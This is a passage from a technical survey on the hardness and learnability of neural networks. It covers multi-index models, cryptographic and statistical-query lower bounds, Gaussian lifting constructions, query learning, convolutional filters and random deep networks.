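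Allowing a small error makes the problem easier. If the inputs and hidden weight vectors have length at most 1 and the output weights are ±1, Goel and colleagues can fit realizable data to within mean squared error ε in time exponential in about k³/ε, times a polynomial in d and the number of examples. For arbitrary labels, the exponent is of order k⁵/ε². They showed, under stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, that the dependence on ε is essentially optimal in both cases. Under those assumptions, a proper learner for a single ReLU with arbitrary labels needs time exponential in 1/ε², while the improper polynomial method from 2016 takes time exponential in only 1/ε.

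The hardness requires inputs of high dimension. Goel and colleagues recount that if the dimension d is constant, an algorithm due to Arora and co-authors finds the best-fitting network of constant width in polynomial time. In *How (and when) can you fit examples to logic-based hypothesis classes*, Benedikt and Mansutti (2026) prove a related result, that fitting yes/no classifiers takes time polynomial in the number of examples if a fixed formula in the arithmetic of the real numbers defines the class, as it does for a ReLU network of fixed size. The main difficulty is therefore reducing the input to a few relevant directions, and no one knows how to do this efficiently under arbitrary distributions.

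### Multi-index models

Both steps of the plan can also work for targets that are not neural networks. A multi-index model is any function that depends on x only through its projection onto an r-dimensional subspace V. In 2025, three papers showed when a learner can find V with Gaussian inputs.

*Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) treats functions with finitely many values, and *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* (2025), by an overlapping group, extends the method to real values. Both build up V step by step, as filtered PCA does. Given the subspace W found so far, the learner selects examples whose labels fall in a narrow range and whose projections onto W fall in a small region. It then checks whether low-degree moments of the selected inputs differ from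 those of a Gaussian in some new direction, and if so, adds that direction to W. Finally, it fits a function on W by brute force.

The power of d depends on a number m. Roughly, m is the lowest degree at which this check always finds something new, unless W already determines the function to the required accuracy. The running time is

d^{O(m)} · 2^{poly(r/ε)},

even if an adversary has changed some of the labels. With clean labels, the second factor improves to 2^{poly(r)} · (1/ε)^{O(r)}. The papers also prove that every statistical query (SQ) algorithm needs resources of order d^{Ω(m)}, including algorithms that transform the labels. Unlike the CSQ bound, this is a limit on filtering too.

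For ReLU networks without biases, m is only 2, because the output grows in proportion to the length of the input, so filtering on large labels changes the second moments. If the network has Lipschitz constant L and an output of root mean square 1, the real-valued algorithm needs d² · 2^{O(r³L²/ε²)} examples. This removes the 2020 result's exponential dependence on the number of hidden units S, so a network with a million units needs no more examples than a small one if both depend on the same r directions. But the number of examples is still exponential in r³/ε². Intersections of halfspaces, which are hard to learn under arbitrary distributions, also have m at most 2. For k halfspaces, the finite-valued algorithm needs about d² · 2^{poly(k/ε)} examples.

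Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, determined the exact power of d in the number of examples needed to find V. The generative leap, ℓ, is the degree of the moment needed at the hardest stage of the search if the learner may apply any function to the labels and to the directions already found. The number of examples is proportional to d^{ℓ/2}, or to d if ℓ is 1. They prove that their algorithm succeeds with this many examples, and that tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data cannot do better.

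The learner compares pairs of examples and gives more weight to pairs with similar labels, which in effect averages over infinitely many filters instead of choosing one. It leaves out the pairing of each example with itself, because for ℓ above 2 the noise from those terms would overwhelm the signal.

The sign of a product of r Gaussian coordinates has ℓ = r, so it requires about d^{r/2} examples. But every continuous piecewise-linear function has ℓ at most 2. This includes ReLU networks of any depth, with biases, so for a fixed network the number of examples needed to find V grows only linearly with d. Even when a function has a large ℓ, almost every linear change of the r coordinates lowers it to 2 or less.

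The constant in front of d can be very large. Damian and colleagues consider the label

y = z_1² + … + z_{r−1}² + sign(z_1 z_2 ⋯ z_r),

where the z_i are the components of x along r perpendicular hidden directions. The sum of squares quickly reveals the subspace of the first r − 1 directions. It does not reveal the directions themselves, because it stays the same when they rotate within that subspace. Finding the last direction requires the sign of z_1⋯z_{r−1}, and therefore the right rotation. They conjecture that any efficient algorithm needs at least d · exp(r) examples for this.

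## Lower bounds that survive the assumptions, 2016–2024

The algorithms for narrow networks, like those for positive or well-conditioned weights, need Gaussian or nearly Gaussian inputs, and the fastest ones also restrict the weights. Several groups have proved lower bounds that hold under one or both of these assumptions. Learning remains hard under either assumption alone, while under both, its difficulty depends on the network's depth and on which weights the restriction excludes.

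### Well-behaved weights, arbitrary inputs

Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, and Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, studied targets of the form

h_W(x) = min(1, Σ_i ReLU(w_i·x)).

This is a one-hidden-layer network with output weights of 1 and its output capped at 1. In the cryptographic reduction of Klivans and Sherstov, a plain sum of ReLUs was zero on exactly the positive examples, but its value on the others depended on the secret key. When the halfspaces have integer weights and the inputs are bits, the cap turns all those other values into 1. Capped sums can therefore express the negation of any AND of such halfspaces, so some matrices W must be hard to learn.

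Shamir asked whether a particular W, such as a randomly chosen one, could be easy to learn. No theorem can show that one fixed target is hard for every algorithm, since an algorithm could ignore the data and output that target. He therefore considered only linearly invariant algorithms, whose predictions stay the same when all the inputs are multiplied by an invertible matrix M. Gradient descent has this property when M is a rotation, and for every invertible M if the data are first whitened, meaning rescaled to vary equally in all directions.

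Suppose such an algorithm learns the target W* under every input distribution. Let W be another matrix of the same shape, and let both have linearly independent columns. Then W = MᵀW* for some invertible M, so Wᵀx = W*ᵀ(Mx). Labelling x with the network W is the same as labelling Mx with the network W*, so the algorithm must also learn W, even if W is one of the hard targets. Assuming well-behaved weights therefore doesn't remove the difficulty when the inputs can have any distribution.

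Daniely and Vardi removed the restriction to invariant algorithms by drawing the weight matrix W at random. Its entries can be independent normal, uniform or ±1 variables, or each weight vector can be uniform on a sphere. An adversary who knows W then chooses the input distribution. If refuting random K-SAT formulas is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a mean squared error of 1/10 with probability 3/4, even when the width is only about log² d. So no property shared by at least 90% of these random matrices can make learning easy under every input distribution.

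A small condition number κ is such a property. For d = 10,000 and width 85, about (ln d)², a standard Gaussian matrix has singular values roughly between 91 and 109, so κ is about 1.2. These networks have positive output weights and nearly orthogonal hidden weight vectors, but they are still hard to learn, at least with the cap on the output.

### Gaussian inputs, arbitrary weights

Shamir also considered the opposite case, with well-behaved inputs and a target ψ(w*·x), where ψ is periodic and w* points in a random direction. This lower bound applies even when the learner can train any differentiable model, including a network of any size. Yehudai and Shamir later used similar periodic functions to prove lower bounds for methods with fixed features.

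Take the target cos(2π w*·x), Gaussian inputs and a learner that fits cos(2π w·x) by adjusting w. Unless w or w* is close to zero, the mean squared error is almost exactly

1 − e^{−2π²‖w − w*‖²} − e^{−2π²‖w + w*‖²}.

This function has no bad local minima, since its only minima are at w* and −w*, where the predictions are perfect. But it is extremely flat elsewhere, and at distance 1 from w* the error differs from 1 by only about 3 × 10^(−9). If w* has length 5 and the learner starts from a random vector of the same length, the distance is about 7 and the difference is below 10^(−428).

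For a general model, the gradient at any fixed setting of the parameters barely depends on w*. If w* has length 2r and the inputs are Gaussian, the variance of the gradient over the choice of w* is of order e^{−Ω(min(d, r²))}, relative to the size of the model's own derivatives. Rounding errors alone would hide a signal this small. The proof uses no unproved assumption, but it covers only methods that use approximate gradients of the error. Representing a wave that oscillates this often also requires many ReLUs.

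Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017), in *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, proved a bound for smaller networks and a wider class of algorithms. Their targets are

f_S(x) = φ(Σ_{i∈S} x_i),

where S is a secret set of coordinates and φ is a wave made of sigmoids, ReLUs or other common units. If s is the steepness of the sigmoids, a width of about s√d is enough, up to logarithmic factors. The input coordinates can be independent draws from any logconcave distribution of variance 1, a family that includes the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on an interval.

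These functions are hard to tell apart. If d is 10,000 and S and T are two random sets, for example, S contains about 2,500 coordinates that T lacks. The sum of those coordinates has a standard deviation of 50, while the wave repeats every 4/s, so even someone who knows the sum over the shared coordinates can barely predict where f_S lies on the wave. Functions of the two labels are therefore nearly uncorrelated, and an SQ algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in d to find S.

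The theorem applies only to queries that do not change abruptly with the label, and it assumes that each answer is only as accurate as an average over about s²d examples. Goel and colleagues point out that it therefore does not rule out gradient descent with large batches. The limit on accuracy also explains why the bound is compatible with tensor decomposition. The hard networks have weight matrices whose condition number is polynomial in d. Tensor methods can learn networks with such weights, but they average over more examples. Song and colleagues conclude only that these methods cannot avoid a polynomial dependence on the dimension and the condition number.

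### How a statistical query can cheat

SQ lower bounds for real-valued labels are hard to prove without restricting the queries. Vempala and Wilmes (2018), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, found that an SQ algorithm can learn almost any real-valued class with a few queries if the form of those queries is unrestricted. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, describe this as a barrier to proving such bounds.

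The trick applies to any finite class in which two different functions almost never take the same value on a random input. A single example (x, y) then determines the target, because only one function in the class satisfies f(x) = y. The learner numbers the functions in binary, then asks for the average, over all examples, of the first bit of the matching function's number. The answer is 0 or 1, so even a rough estimate reveals the bit. With one query per bit, d queries identify the target in a class of 2^d functions.

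A statistical query (SQ) algorithm can use queries that are infeasible to compute, because the SQ model counts only the queries and their accuracy. To evaluate such a query on one example, a real algorithm might have to search all 2^d functions.

Vempala and Wilmes proved that learning a certain family of degree-k polynomials on the sphere takes either d^{Ω(k)} statistical queries or queries accurate to within d^{-Ω(k)}. The proof requires one of three conditions: the queries are correlations with the label, the queries are functions that change slowly with the label, or the labels have Gaussian noise, so that many functions fit each example. The bound nearly matches their upper bound, which shows that gradient descent on the output weights of d^{O(k)} random units does about as well as the best polynomial of degree k, provided the activation has components of every degree involved.

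The earlier lower bounds for one hidden layer under Gaussian inputs also hold only for correlational queries. A lower bound without any restriction on the queries requires a family of networks in which any two members agree on a substantial fraction of the inputs. Chen and colleagues built such a family with two hidden layers, starting from a technique that converts hard problems about bits into hard problems about Gaussian inputs.

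### Lifting Boolean examples to Gaussian ones

Daniely and Vardi, who proved the 2020 result on natural weights, introduced this technique in 2021. Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn ReLU networks from Gaussian examples, and we want to use it to learn a hard Boolean function f with values 0 and 1. The available examples are pairs (x, f(x)), where x is a uniformly random string of d bits.

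The inputs are easy to turn into Gaussians by drawing the absolute value of a standard normal variable for each bit and making it positive if the bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. The resulting vector z is exactly a standard Gaussian, and x = sign(z), where sign(t) is 1 for positive t and 0 otherwise. The label f(x) is therefore f(sign(z)).

The difficulty is that the sign function jumps at zero, and a ReLU network is continuous. If the weights could be arbitrarily large, a network could approximate the jump so well that the difference would never show up in the data. With polynomially bounded weights it needs a visible ramp, such as

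N_1(t) = [ReLU(t + δ) − ReLU(t − δ)] / 2δ,

which equals sign(t) unless t lies between −δ and δ. Daniely and Vardi's solution was to hide the ramp. They used a second function, N_2(t), which is 1 when |t| ≤ δ, falls to 0 as |t| grows to 2δ, and stays there. The lifted network is

F(z) = ReLU(f(N_1(z)) − Σ_j N_2(z_j)).

If some coordinate lies on the ramp, the sum is at least 1 and the output is zero. If no coordinate does, N_1(z) is exactly sign(z). In both cases,

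F(z) = ReLU(f(x) − Σ_j N_2(z_j)).

The right-hand side contains only z and the known label f(x), so one can compute the new labels without knowing f.

For example, let δ = 0.01 and z = (0.8, −1.3, 0.015). The bits are 1, 0 and 1, and N_2 is 0.5 at the last coordinate and 0 at the others. The new label is 0.5 if f(x) = 1 and 0 if f(x) = 0. If the last coordinate were 0.005, it would lie on the ramp, and the label would be 0 either way. With d = 1,000 and δ = 10^(−5), only about 1.6% of the examples have any coordinate within 2δ of zero. F(z) equals f(x) on the rest, so anyone who can predict F can predict f.

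The lift adds a layer of ReLUs at the bottom, to compute N_1 and N_2, and another ReLU at the output.

### Local pseudorandom generators

The lift needs a Boolean function that a shallow network can compute but that is hard to learn under a simple input distribution. The 2021 paper obtained one from local pseudorandom generators.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. In Goldreich's construction, proposed in 2000, the secret x has n bits, and each output bit is the result of applying a fixed rule P to k of them, at positions chosen at random and made public. The generator is local if k is constant. The assumption is that for every constant s there are a k and a P for which n^s output bits look random to every polynomial-time algorithm. One candidate rule, which combines an XOR of some of the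 bits with a majority vote of others, has withstood all known attacks.

Each output bit is a labelled example. The input is the list of k positions, and the label is P applied to the secret bits at those positions. A learner that predicted the labels of new lists could be used to tell the output from random bits.

The encoding of the lists keeps the network shallow. Each position becomes a block of n bits that are all 1 except for a 0 at that position. Suppose the secret is 0110. The first bit that P reads is 1 exactly when the first block has its 0 at position 2 or 3, and therefore has 1s at positions 1 and 4. That condition is an AND of two input bits. Matching a pattern on all k blocks is also an AND of input bits, and P accepts at most 2^k patterns, so the whole function is an OR of at most 2^k ANDs.

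After lifting, this proves that networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output are hard to learn under Gaussian inputs, if local pseudorandom generators exist. Chen and colleagues count the output ReLU as a third hidden layer.

### Removing the output activation

The output ReLU sets the label to zero whenever a coordinate lies on the ramp. Chen and colleagues found a way to do this with a linear output, provided f has the form σ(h(x)), where h is an integer that takes only polynomially many values. The parity of the bits in a set S is one example. There h(x) is the number of 1s in S, and σ(t) is 1 if t is odd. One can then write f as a sum over the possible values t*,

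f(x) = Σ_{t*} σ(t*) · 1{h(x) = t*}.

They replaced the indicator 1{h(x) = t*} by a single layer of ReLUs that also depends on the numbers s_j = N_2(z_j). It has to vanish when h(x) − t* is a nonzero integer and also when any s_j is 1. With two coordinates, and with t standing for h − t*, start from

ψ(s_1, s_2; t) = ReLU(t − s_1 + s_2) + ReLU(t + s_1 − s_2) − ReLU(2t).

If t is an integer above zero, the first two units are active and add up to 2t, which the third cancels. If t is an integer below zero, all three are off. Only t = 0 gives something other than zero, namely |s_1 − s_2|. Now take the combination

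ψ(s_1, s_2; t) − ψ(1, s_2; t) − ψ(s_1, 1; t) + ψ(1, 1; t).

If s_1 = 1 or s_2 = 1, the first two terms cancel and so do the last two, for every t. At t = 0 the combination equals 2 max(s_1, s_2) − 2, which is −2 when neither coordinate is near the ramp. The label is then a known multiple of f(x).

For d coordinates, the same formula has 2^d terms. Chen and colleagues shortened it to about d^m terms, where m grows very slowly with d. Their version works as long as at most m coordinates lie on their ramps at once. If the ramps are narrow enough, inputs that violate this condition are so rare that no efficient learner would see one. The shorter formula gives useful labels only on a small fraction of the inputs, so the hardness result applies when the learner must reach an error of one over some polynomial in d.

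Applying this lift to parities produces networks with two hidden layers and no activation on the output. Every SQ algorithm that learns them under Gaussian inputs needs either more than polynomially many queries or an accuracy finer than any inverse polynomial. The theorem requires no unproved assumption and was the first general SQ lower bound for learning ReLU networks of any depth from noise-free labels. The cheating algorithm does not work here because two parities agree on half of all bit strings, and the lifted networks agree wherever the parities do. Filtered PCA is an SQ algorithm that handles any depth, but it does not contradict the theorem because these networks have biases and their size grows with d.

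### Learning with rounding

Parities are not a convincing hard problem, because an algorithm that looks at individual examples can learn them. It can keep only the examples whose labels determine f(x), read the signs, and solve for S by Gaussian elimination. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the argument with functions from lattice cryptography.

Regev's 2005 cryptosystem relies on the hardness of learning with errors, the problem of distinguishing noisy values of w·x modulo q from random numbers, given the random vectors x but not the secret vector w of n integers. The errors make the problem hard, but a noise-free network cannot produce them. Learning with rounding replaces them with a fixed rule, which divides w·x modulo q by q/p and rounds the result to the nearest integer, modulo p. If q = 16, p = 4 and w·x modulo 16 is 7, the quotient is 1.75 and the label is 2.

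The rounded label depends only on the integer w·x, which takes at most about q²n values, so the construction applies. Since each coordinate of x is now an integer from 0 to q − 1 instead of a bit, the lift divides the line into q intervals of equal Gaussian probability. A polynomial-time learner for networks with two hidden layers would then solve the learning-with-rounding problem in slightly more than polynomial time.

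The hardness of learning with rounding is a less well-supported assumption than the hardness of learning with errors. For polynomially large q, cryptographers can derive the first from the second only if q exceeds the number of examples by a sufficient factor, but the theorem needs hardness for any polynomial number of examples. Cryptographers conjecture that this holds, and several proposals for quantum-resistant encryption rely on learning with rounding.

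### Restricting both inputs and weights

Awasthi and colleagues proved that networks with one hidden layer become easy to learn after smoothing, which adds small random changes to their weights. Daniely and colleagues showed in 2023 that, if local pseudorandom generators exist, smoothing is not enough for networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output, so hardness is not limited to very particular networks like the lifted ones. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to every weight and bias, and the inputs are also Gaussian. Under the same assumption, no algorithm learns the smoothed networks in time polynomial in the dimension, the size of the network and its weights, 1/ε and 1/τ.

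The hard network is

ReLU(1 − A(z) − B(z) − C(z)),

where A, B and C are sums of ReLUs that act as detectors. Some unit of A turns on if the rule P gives 1. A unit of B turns on if the input does not encode a valid list of positions, and a unit of C if some coordinate lies on a ramp. When any detector is on, the output is 0. Otherwise, it is 1.

Every detector has a safety margin. To test whether all bits z_l in a set I equal 1, for instance, the unit computes

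ReLU(3 Σ_{l∈I} z_l − 3|I| + 2).

The quantity inside is 2 if they do and at most −1 otherwise. If τ is a small enough inverse polynomial, the noise changes each unit's input by at most 1/2, which is too little to switch any detector on or off.

The reduction must also produce the noisy network's labels without access to the weights in A, which depend on the secret x, but these weights never affect the label. A detector in A that is off contributes nothing, and one that is on makes the output 0 however large its value is. When all detectors are off, the label is the output unit's noisy bias, which the reduction sampled itself.

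Hard weights of this kind are therefore common enough that random noise does not remove them. Noise also makes the weight matrices non-degenerate with high probability, so learning remains hard even if every weight matrix has smallest singular value at least 1/poly(d). However, for one hidden layer without an output activation, an efficient algorithm exists under the same condition on W.

The proof depends on the output ReLU, because with a linear output the label would include the size of A, which depends on the secret. Daniely and colleagues therefore list two cases their theorem does not settle for Gaussian inputs and non-degenerate weights: one hidden layer with an output activation, and two hidden layers without one. They also leave open whether noise large enough to make the network nearly random would help.

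A second theorem in the same paper shows that, under the same assumption, learning is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and an output activation when the inputs are smoothed but not Gaussian. Each input is a random bit string, in which each bit is 0 with probability 1/√d, plus Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise is also added to the weights.

### One hidden layer and one secret direction

None of these constructions applies to one-hidden-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and a linear output, the case with the most known learning algorithms. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved that these networks are also hard to learn if the weights are arbitrary, the units have biases and the labels contain a little Gaussian noise. The proof allows any noise standard deviation that is one over a polynomial in the input dimension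 d, and it requires the width to grow faster than √(d log d).

Their starting point is a continuous version of learning with errors, which Joan Bruna and co-authors introduced in 2021. The secret is a random unit vector w. The examples are Gaussian vectors x with labels

γ w·x + e, modulo 1,

where e is a small Gaussian error. Taking a number modulo 1 keeps only its fractional part. For γ ≥ 2√d and errors of inverse polynomial size, an algorithm that distinguishes these labels from uniformly random ones would give a fast quantum algorithm for approximating the length of the shortest vector in any lattice to within a polynomial factor.

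A network cannot compute a remainder modulo 1, because the remainder is discontinuous, but a triangular wave φ of period 1 is continuous. Let φ(t) = t for t between −1/4 and 1/4, and φ(t) = 1/2 − t for t between 1/4 and 3/4. The label is γ w·x + e modulo 1, and φ has period 1, so applying φ to the label gives φ(γ w·x + e). The slope of φ is at most 1 in absolute value, so this value is within |e| of φ(γ w·x).

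The remaining difference, e, is small but depends on x in a complicated way. Song, Zadik and Bruna stopped here in 2021, with a hardness result for small adversarial noise. Li and colleagues added fresh Gaussian noise to the labels, with a standard deviation σ much larger than that of e. If σ is 1,000 times larger, any test has an advantage of at most 0.0004 in distinguishing one such example from φ(γ w·x) plus pure Gaussian noise. They chose e small enough to keep the total advantage over all the examples small too.

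The last step is to write φ as a network. On the interval from −1 to 1 it is exactly

ReLU(t + 1) − 2 ReLU(t + ¾) + 2 ReLU(t + ¼) − 2 ReLU(t − ¼) + 2 ReLU(t − ¾) − ReLU(t − 1).

The first unit starts the wave with slope 1, and each later unit reverses the slope, except the last, which makes it zero. At t = ¼, for instance, the sum is 1.25 − 2 + 1 = 0.25. Covering the interval from −R to R takes 4R + 2 units. In the network, t = γ w·x. For d = 10,000 and γ = 2√d = 200, choosing R = 1,200 covers every input with |w·x| ≤ 6, which is all but about two in a billion, and the network has 4,802 units.

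All the hidden weight vectors are the same vector, γw. The units differ only in their biases, and their output weights alternate in sign. These features tie the construction closely to the assumptions behind the positive results:

- Parallel weight vectors make the condition number infinite, so the tensor methods do not apply.
- With positive output weights, any sum of ReLUs is a convex function. Along the direction w it could fall and then rise, but it could not oscillate.
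- Without biases, parallel units reduce to one multiple of ReLU(w·x) and one of ReLU(−w·x), which have a single kink between them.

The two main ways of finding relevant directions also fail to find w. The wave's low-degree Hermite moments are smaller than e^(−700,000) when γ = 200, because its positive and negative parts cancel almost perfectly. Filtering on the label, which revealed the hidden plane of the alternating networks, does not help because any function of φ(γ w·x) is also a wave in the same direction with the same period, so the inputs still look Gaussian after examples are selected by label.

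Always predicting the average label gives a mean squared error of 1/48, excluding noise. If the lattice problem is hard for quantum computers, even weak learning is hard, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on this error by an inverse polynomial in d.

Under a stronger assumption, the label noise can be much smaller than an inverse polynomial. Li and colleagues allow a standard deviation of 2^(−d^η) for any constant η below 1/2, assuming that lattice problems are hard even to approximate within a factor of the form 2^(n^c), for a constant c < 1 that depends on η. The best polynomial-time method, the LLL algorithm of 1982, guarantees only a factor exponential in n. The theorem of Li and colleagues does not cover exponentially small noise or exact labels. Hardness may not extend to that case, since Song, Zadik and Bruna used LLL to learn a cosine of one secret direction when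 the noise is exponentially small. Such a method breaks down with any realistic amount of noise.

### Learners that choose their inputs

All these lower bounds assume random examples, but someone copying a deployed model can often choose the inputs and observe the outputs. The triangular wave is then easy to learn. The learner asks for the exact labels of a point x and of d nearby points, each of which changes one coordinate slightly. Unless x is next to a kink, the differences from x's label are proportional to the coordinates of γw, so d + 1 queries reveal the secret direction. The 2021 algorithm by Chen, Klivans and Meka can efficiently learn every one-hidden-layer ReLU network from such queries.

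Queries do not help at greater depth. Chen and colleagues based this result on pseudorandom functions, which have a secret key and which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random function, even if it can query any point. Such a function is unlearnable on bit strings almost by definition, as Valiant observed in 1984. The original lift extends this hardness to Gaussian inputs. When the learner asks for the label of a vector z, the reduction queries the Boolean function at sign(z), subtracts Σ_j N_2(z_j), and applies a ReLU. Even on a ramp, where the network changes fastest, a query reveals no more than one value of the Boolean function.

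Threshold circuits with four layers can compute pseudorandom functions if the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a standard one in public-key cryptography, is true. ReLU networks can simulate these circuits layer by layer, and extending the result to Gaussian inputs adds two layers. Under this assumption, therefore, no efficient algorithm can learn networks with six hidden layers from queries, even to a mean squared error of 1/16 on Gaussian inputs. Assuming that learning with errors is hard leads to the same conclusion for some larger constant depth. Between one and six hidden layers, whether efficient learning from queries is possible seems to depend on the minimum depth a circuit needs to compute a pseudorandom function, a long-standing open question in circuit complexity.

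## Shared filters, random weights and hierarchical targets, 2014–2026

Gaussian inputs and non-degenerate weights are not enough to make networks with two hidden layers and an output activation learnable. Filtered PCA handles any depth but takes time exponential in the number of hidden units. Positive results for deep networks therefore rely on other assumptions, for example about how the units are connected, how the weights were generated, or what the intermediate layers compute. The simplest such assumption is that all the units in a layer share one weight vector, which helps even with a single hidden layer.

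### One filter, many patches

A convolutional layer applies one short weight vector, the filter, to many patches of the input. Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, studied the case where the patches x[1], …, x[k] do not overlap and the network averages the results:

f(x) = (1/k) (ReLU(w·x[1]) + … + ReLU(w·x[k])).

With six inputs, three patches and a filter (u, v), the hidden weight vectors are

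(u, v, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, u, v, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0, u, v).

This layer has two unknown weights, whereas three unrestricted units would have 18. Because the weight vectors are also orthogonal and the output weights positive, tensor methods could recover them from Gaussian inputs. Sharing allows a much simpler method. In any ReLU network without biases, the average of f(x)x is only a weighted sum of the hidden weight vectors. Here that sum is (u, v, u, v, u, v)/6, so one can read off the filter.

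Brutzkus and Globerson asked whether gradient descent also finds the true filter. Under Gaussian inputs, the squared error depends only on the length of the learner's filter and its angle to the true one. The gradient is zero only at the global minimum and at a saddle point where the learner's filter points in exactly the opposite direction to the true one. Every step reduces the angle, so gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids the saddle, and the error falls to order ε within about 1/ε² steps. The theorem assumes exact gradients of the expected error, not estimates from examples.

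For arbitrary inputs the same problem is NP-complete, by a reduction from a version of set splitting. The reduction uses inputs that undo the weight sharing. The filter consists of k blocks w_1, …, w_k, and patch i contains a vector z in its i-th block and zeros elsewhere, so unit i computes ReLU(w_i·z), as if it had its own weights. In a test with 800 examples of each kind of input, an adaptive form of gradient descent recovered the filter from Gaussian inputs but stalled on the set-splitting inputs at a loss of 0.06, compared with about 0.1 for a filter of zeros. Daniely and Vardi showed that, for improper learners, choosing the filter at random does not help with arbitrary inputs either.

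### Overlapping patches

In practice patches usually overlap, and gradient descent can then fail even on Gaussian inputs. One example is a two-weight filter that moves one coordinate at a time and has true value (−1, 1). A quarter of the time, the learner starts with a positive first weight and a negative second one. Small steps never change those signs, so it can't reach the true filter. Restarting seems to be a good remedy. Across more than 1,200 target filters of various sizes, Brutzkus and Globerson estimated that at least one random start in 17 leads to the global minimum.

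Goel, Klivans and Meka (2018), in *Learning One Convolutional Layer with Overlapping Patches*, changed the update instead. Let s be the sum of all the patches. If x and −x are equally likely, the averaging trick that Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues used for networks with several outputs removes the ReLU here too, so

E[f(x)s] = (1/2k) E[ssᵀ] w.

This gives one linear equation for each filter weight. For example, if the patches are (x_1, x_2) and (x_2, x_3), with independent coordinates of variance 1, then s = (x_1 + x_2, x_2 + x_3), and E[ssᵀ] has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere. For the filter (−1, 1), the left-hand side is (−¼, ¼), and solving the equations recovers (−1, 1).

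Their algorithm, Convotron, in effect solves these equations one example at a time. For each example, it adds η(y − h(x))s to the filter, where h(x) is the current prediction and η is the step size. Like Alphatron, it leaves out the derivative of the activation. The average update is a fixed positive definite matrix times the difference between the true filter and the current one, so the algorithm can't get stuck in a local minimum. The inputs need not be Gaussian, and the labels can be noisy if the noise averages to zero at every x.

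The remaining condition is that E[ssᵀ] is well-conditioned. Goel and colleagues proved that this holds for the usual sliding windows in one and two dimensions whenever the input covariance is well-conditioned. The condition fails for the patches (x_1, x_2) and (x_2, x_1), but in that case the filters (u, v) and (v, u) define the same function, so no algorithm could tell them apart. Goel and colleagues also point out how strong the earlier assumptions were, since with Gaussian inputs a single patch that overlaps no other is enough to find the filter, regardless of how the other patches are arranged.

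These results all cover a single filter and an unweighted average. *Improved Learning of One-hidden-layer Convolutional Neural Networks with Overlaps* (Du and Goel, 2018) extended the guarantee to unknown output weights. The 2017 result for several filters that Goel and colleagues cite still required Gaussian inputs and disjoint patches.

### Random weights in deep networks

Another way to exclude the cryptographic networks is to assume that the weights are random. An early result, *Provable Bounds for Learning Some Deep Representations* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2013; conference version 2014), concerns networks that generate data. A few randomly chosen units in the top layer switch on, and their signals pass down through ℓ hidden layers of threshold units to an observed layer. The learner sees only the observed layer, with no inputs or labels, and must reconstruct the network.

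Each unit connects to about D = n^γ random units in the next layer, where n is the width of a layer, and the connections have random weights. Units with a common parent tend to be on together, and the algorithm uses this to work upwards from the observed data. Suppose a fraction ρ of the units in the layer above are on. Two units with positive connections to the same parent are both on with probability at least 0.9ρ, and two without a common parent with probability at most (ρD)². For D = 20 and ρ = 0.0001, these bounds are 0.00009 and 0.000004, so counting how often two units are on together shows whether they share a parent. Reconstructing the connections from these pairs is NP-complete in general but easy for sparse random graphs.

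The learner can then work out which parents were on. If the weights are ±1, a parent that is on switches on nearly all of the D/2 units to which it has positive connections, and few others. Running the layer in reverse with a threshold of 0.2D therefore recovers the hidden values almost perfectly, and these become the data for the next layer up. For these weights, the whole procedure takes time of order n²ℓ. But γ must be below 1/(ℓ+1), which makes deep networks very sparse. With nine hidden layers of a million units, each unit would have at most four connections to the next layer.

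For dense random networks that map inputs to labels, depth itself eventually makes learning hard. Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019), in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, considered layers of n sign units with random Gaussian weights, applied to n input bits. If two inputs have cosine similarity c, their images after one layer have an average similarity of

(2/π) arcsin c.

When c is near zero, this is about 0.64c, so similarities shrink geometrically with depth. In a very wide network, two inputs with similarity 0.9 are down to 0.14 after five layers and 0.015 after ten. Once inputs that started close together have almost unrelated representations, no simple function of the input predicts the label. Das and colleagues proved that the average squared correlation between the network's output and any fixed bounded function falls exponentially with depth.

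When the depth grows faster than log n, the correlations are smaller than any inverse polynomial. Because the labels are ±1, this means that no efficient SQ algorithm can learn the network. Das and colleagues also gave a nearly matching positive result that uses only linear predictors. In their experiments, modern training methods did well on shallow random networks, but their performance fell rapidly as depth increased.

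By contrast, *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (Daniely, 2023) proved that for any fixed depth and error ε, a polynomial-time algorithm learns random networks with Xavier initialization, which scales the weights so that signals keep a constant size. The inputs can have any distribution on the sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. For a fixed input x on this sphere and a random weight vector w, the product w·x is standard normal. A polynomial that approximates the activation well on average over the Gaussian is therefore accurate for most units, and composing such polynomials gives a low-degree approximation to the network. SGD on a ReLU network can learn this approximation.

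Daniely's theorem is compatible with Daniely and Vardi's hardness result for networks with natural random weights, because Daniely fixes the input distribution before the weights are drawn, while Daniely and Vardi let an adversary choose it after seeing the weights. The degree of the polynomial also grows as ε shrinks, so even for the most favourable activations the running time is d raised to a power of log(1/ε), which is not fully polynomial.

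### Labels for every intermediate concept

Random networks of constant depth are learnable because they are close to low-degree polynomials, so their learnability gives no reason to use a deep learner. Three results from 2026 concern targets that a learner can build up layer by layer.

In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, January 2026), every example has n yes/no labels arranged in levels. Each label in the lowest level is the sign of a low-degree polynomial in the input, and each label in a higher level is the sign of a low-degree polynomial in labels from the level below. The learner sees all n labels of every training example but does not know which level each label belongs to. The inputs can follow any distribution.

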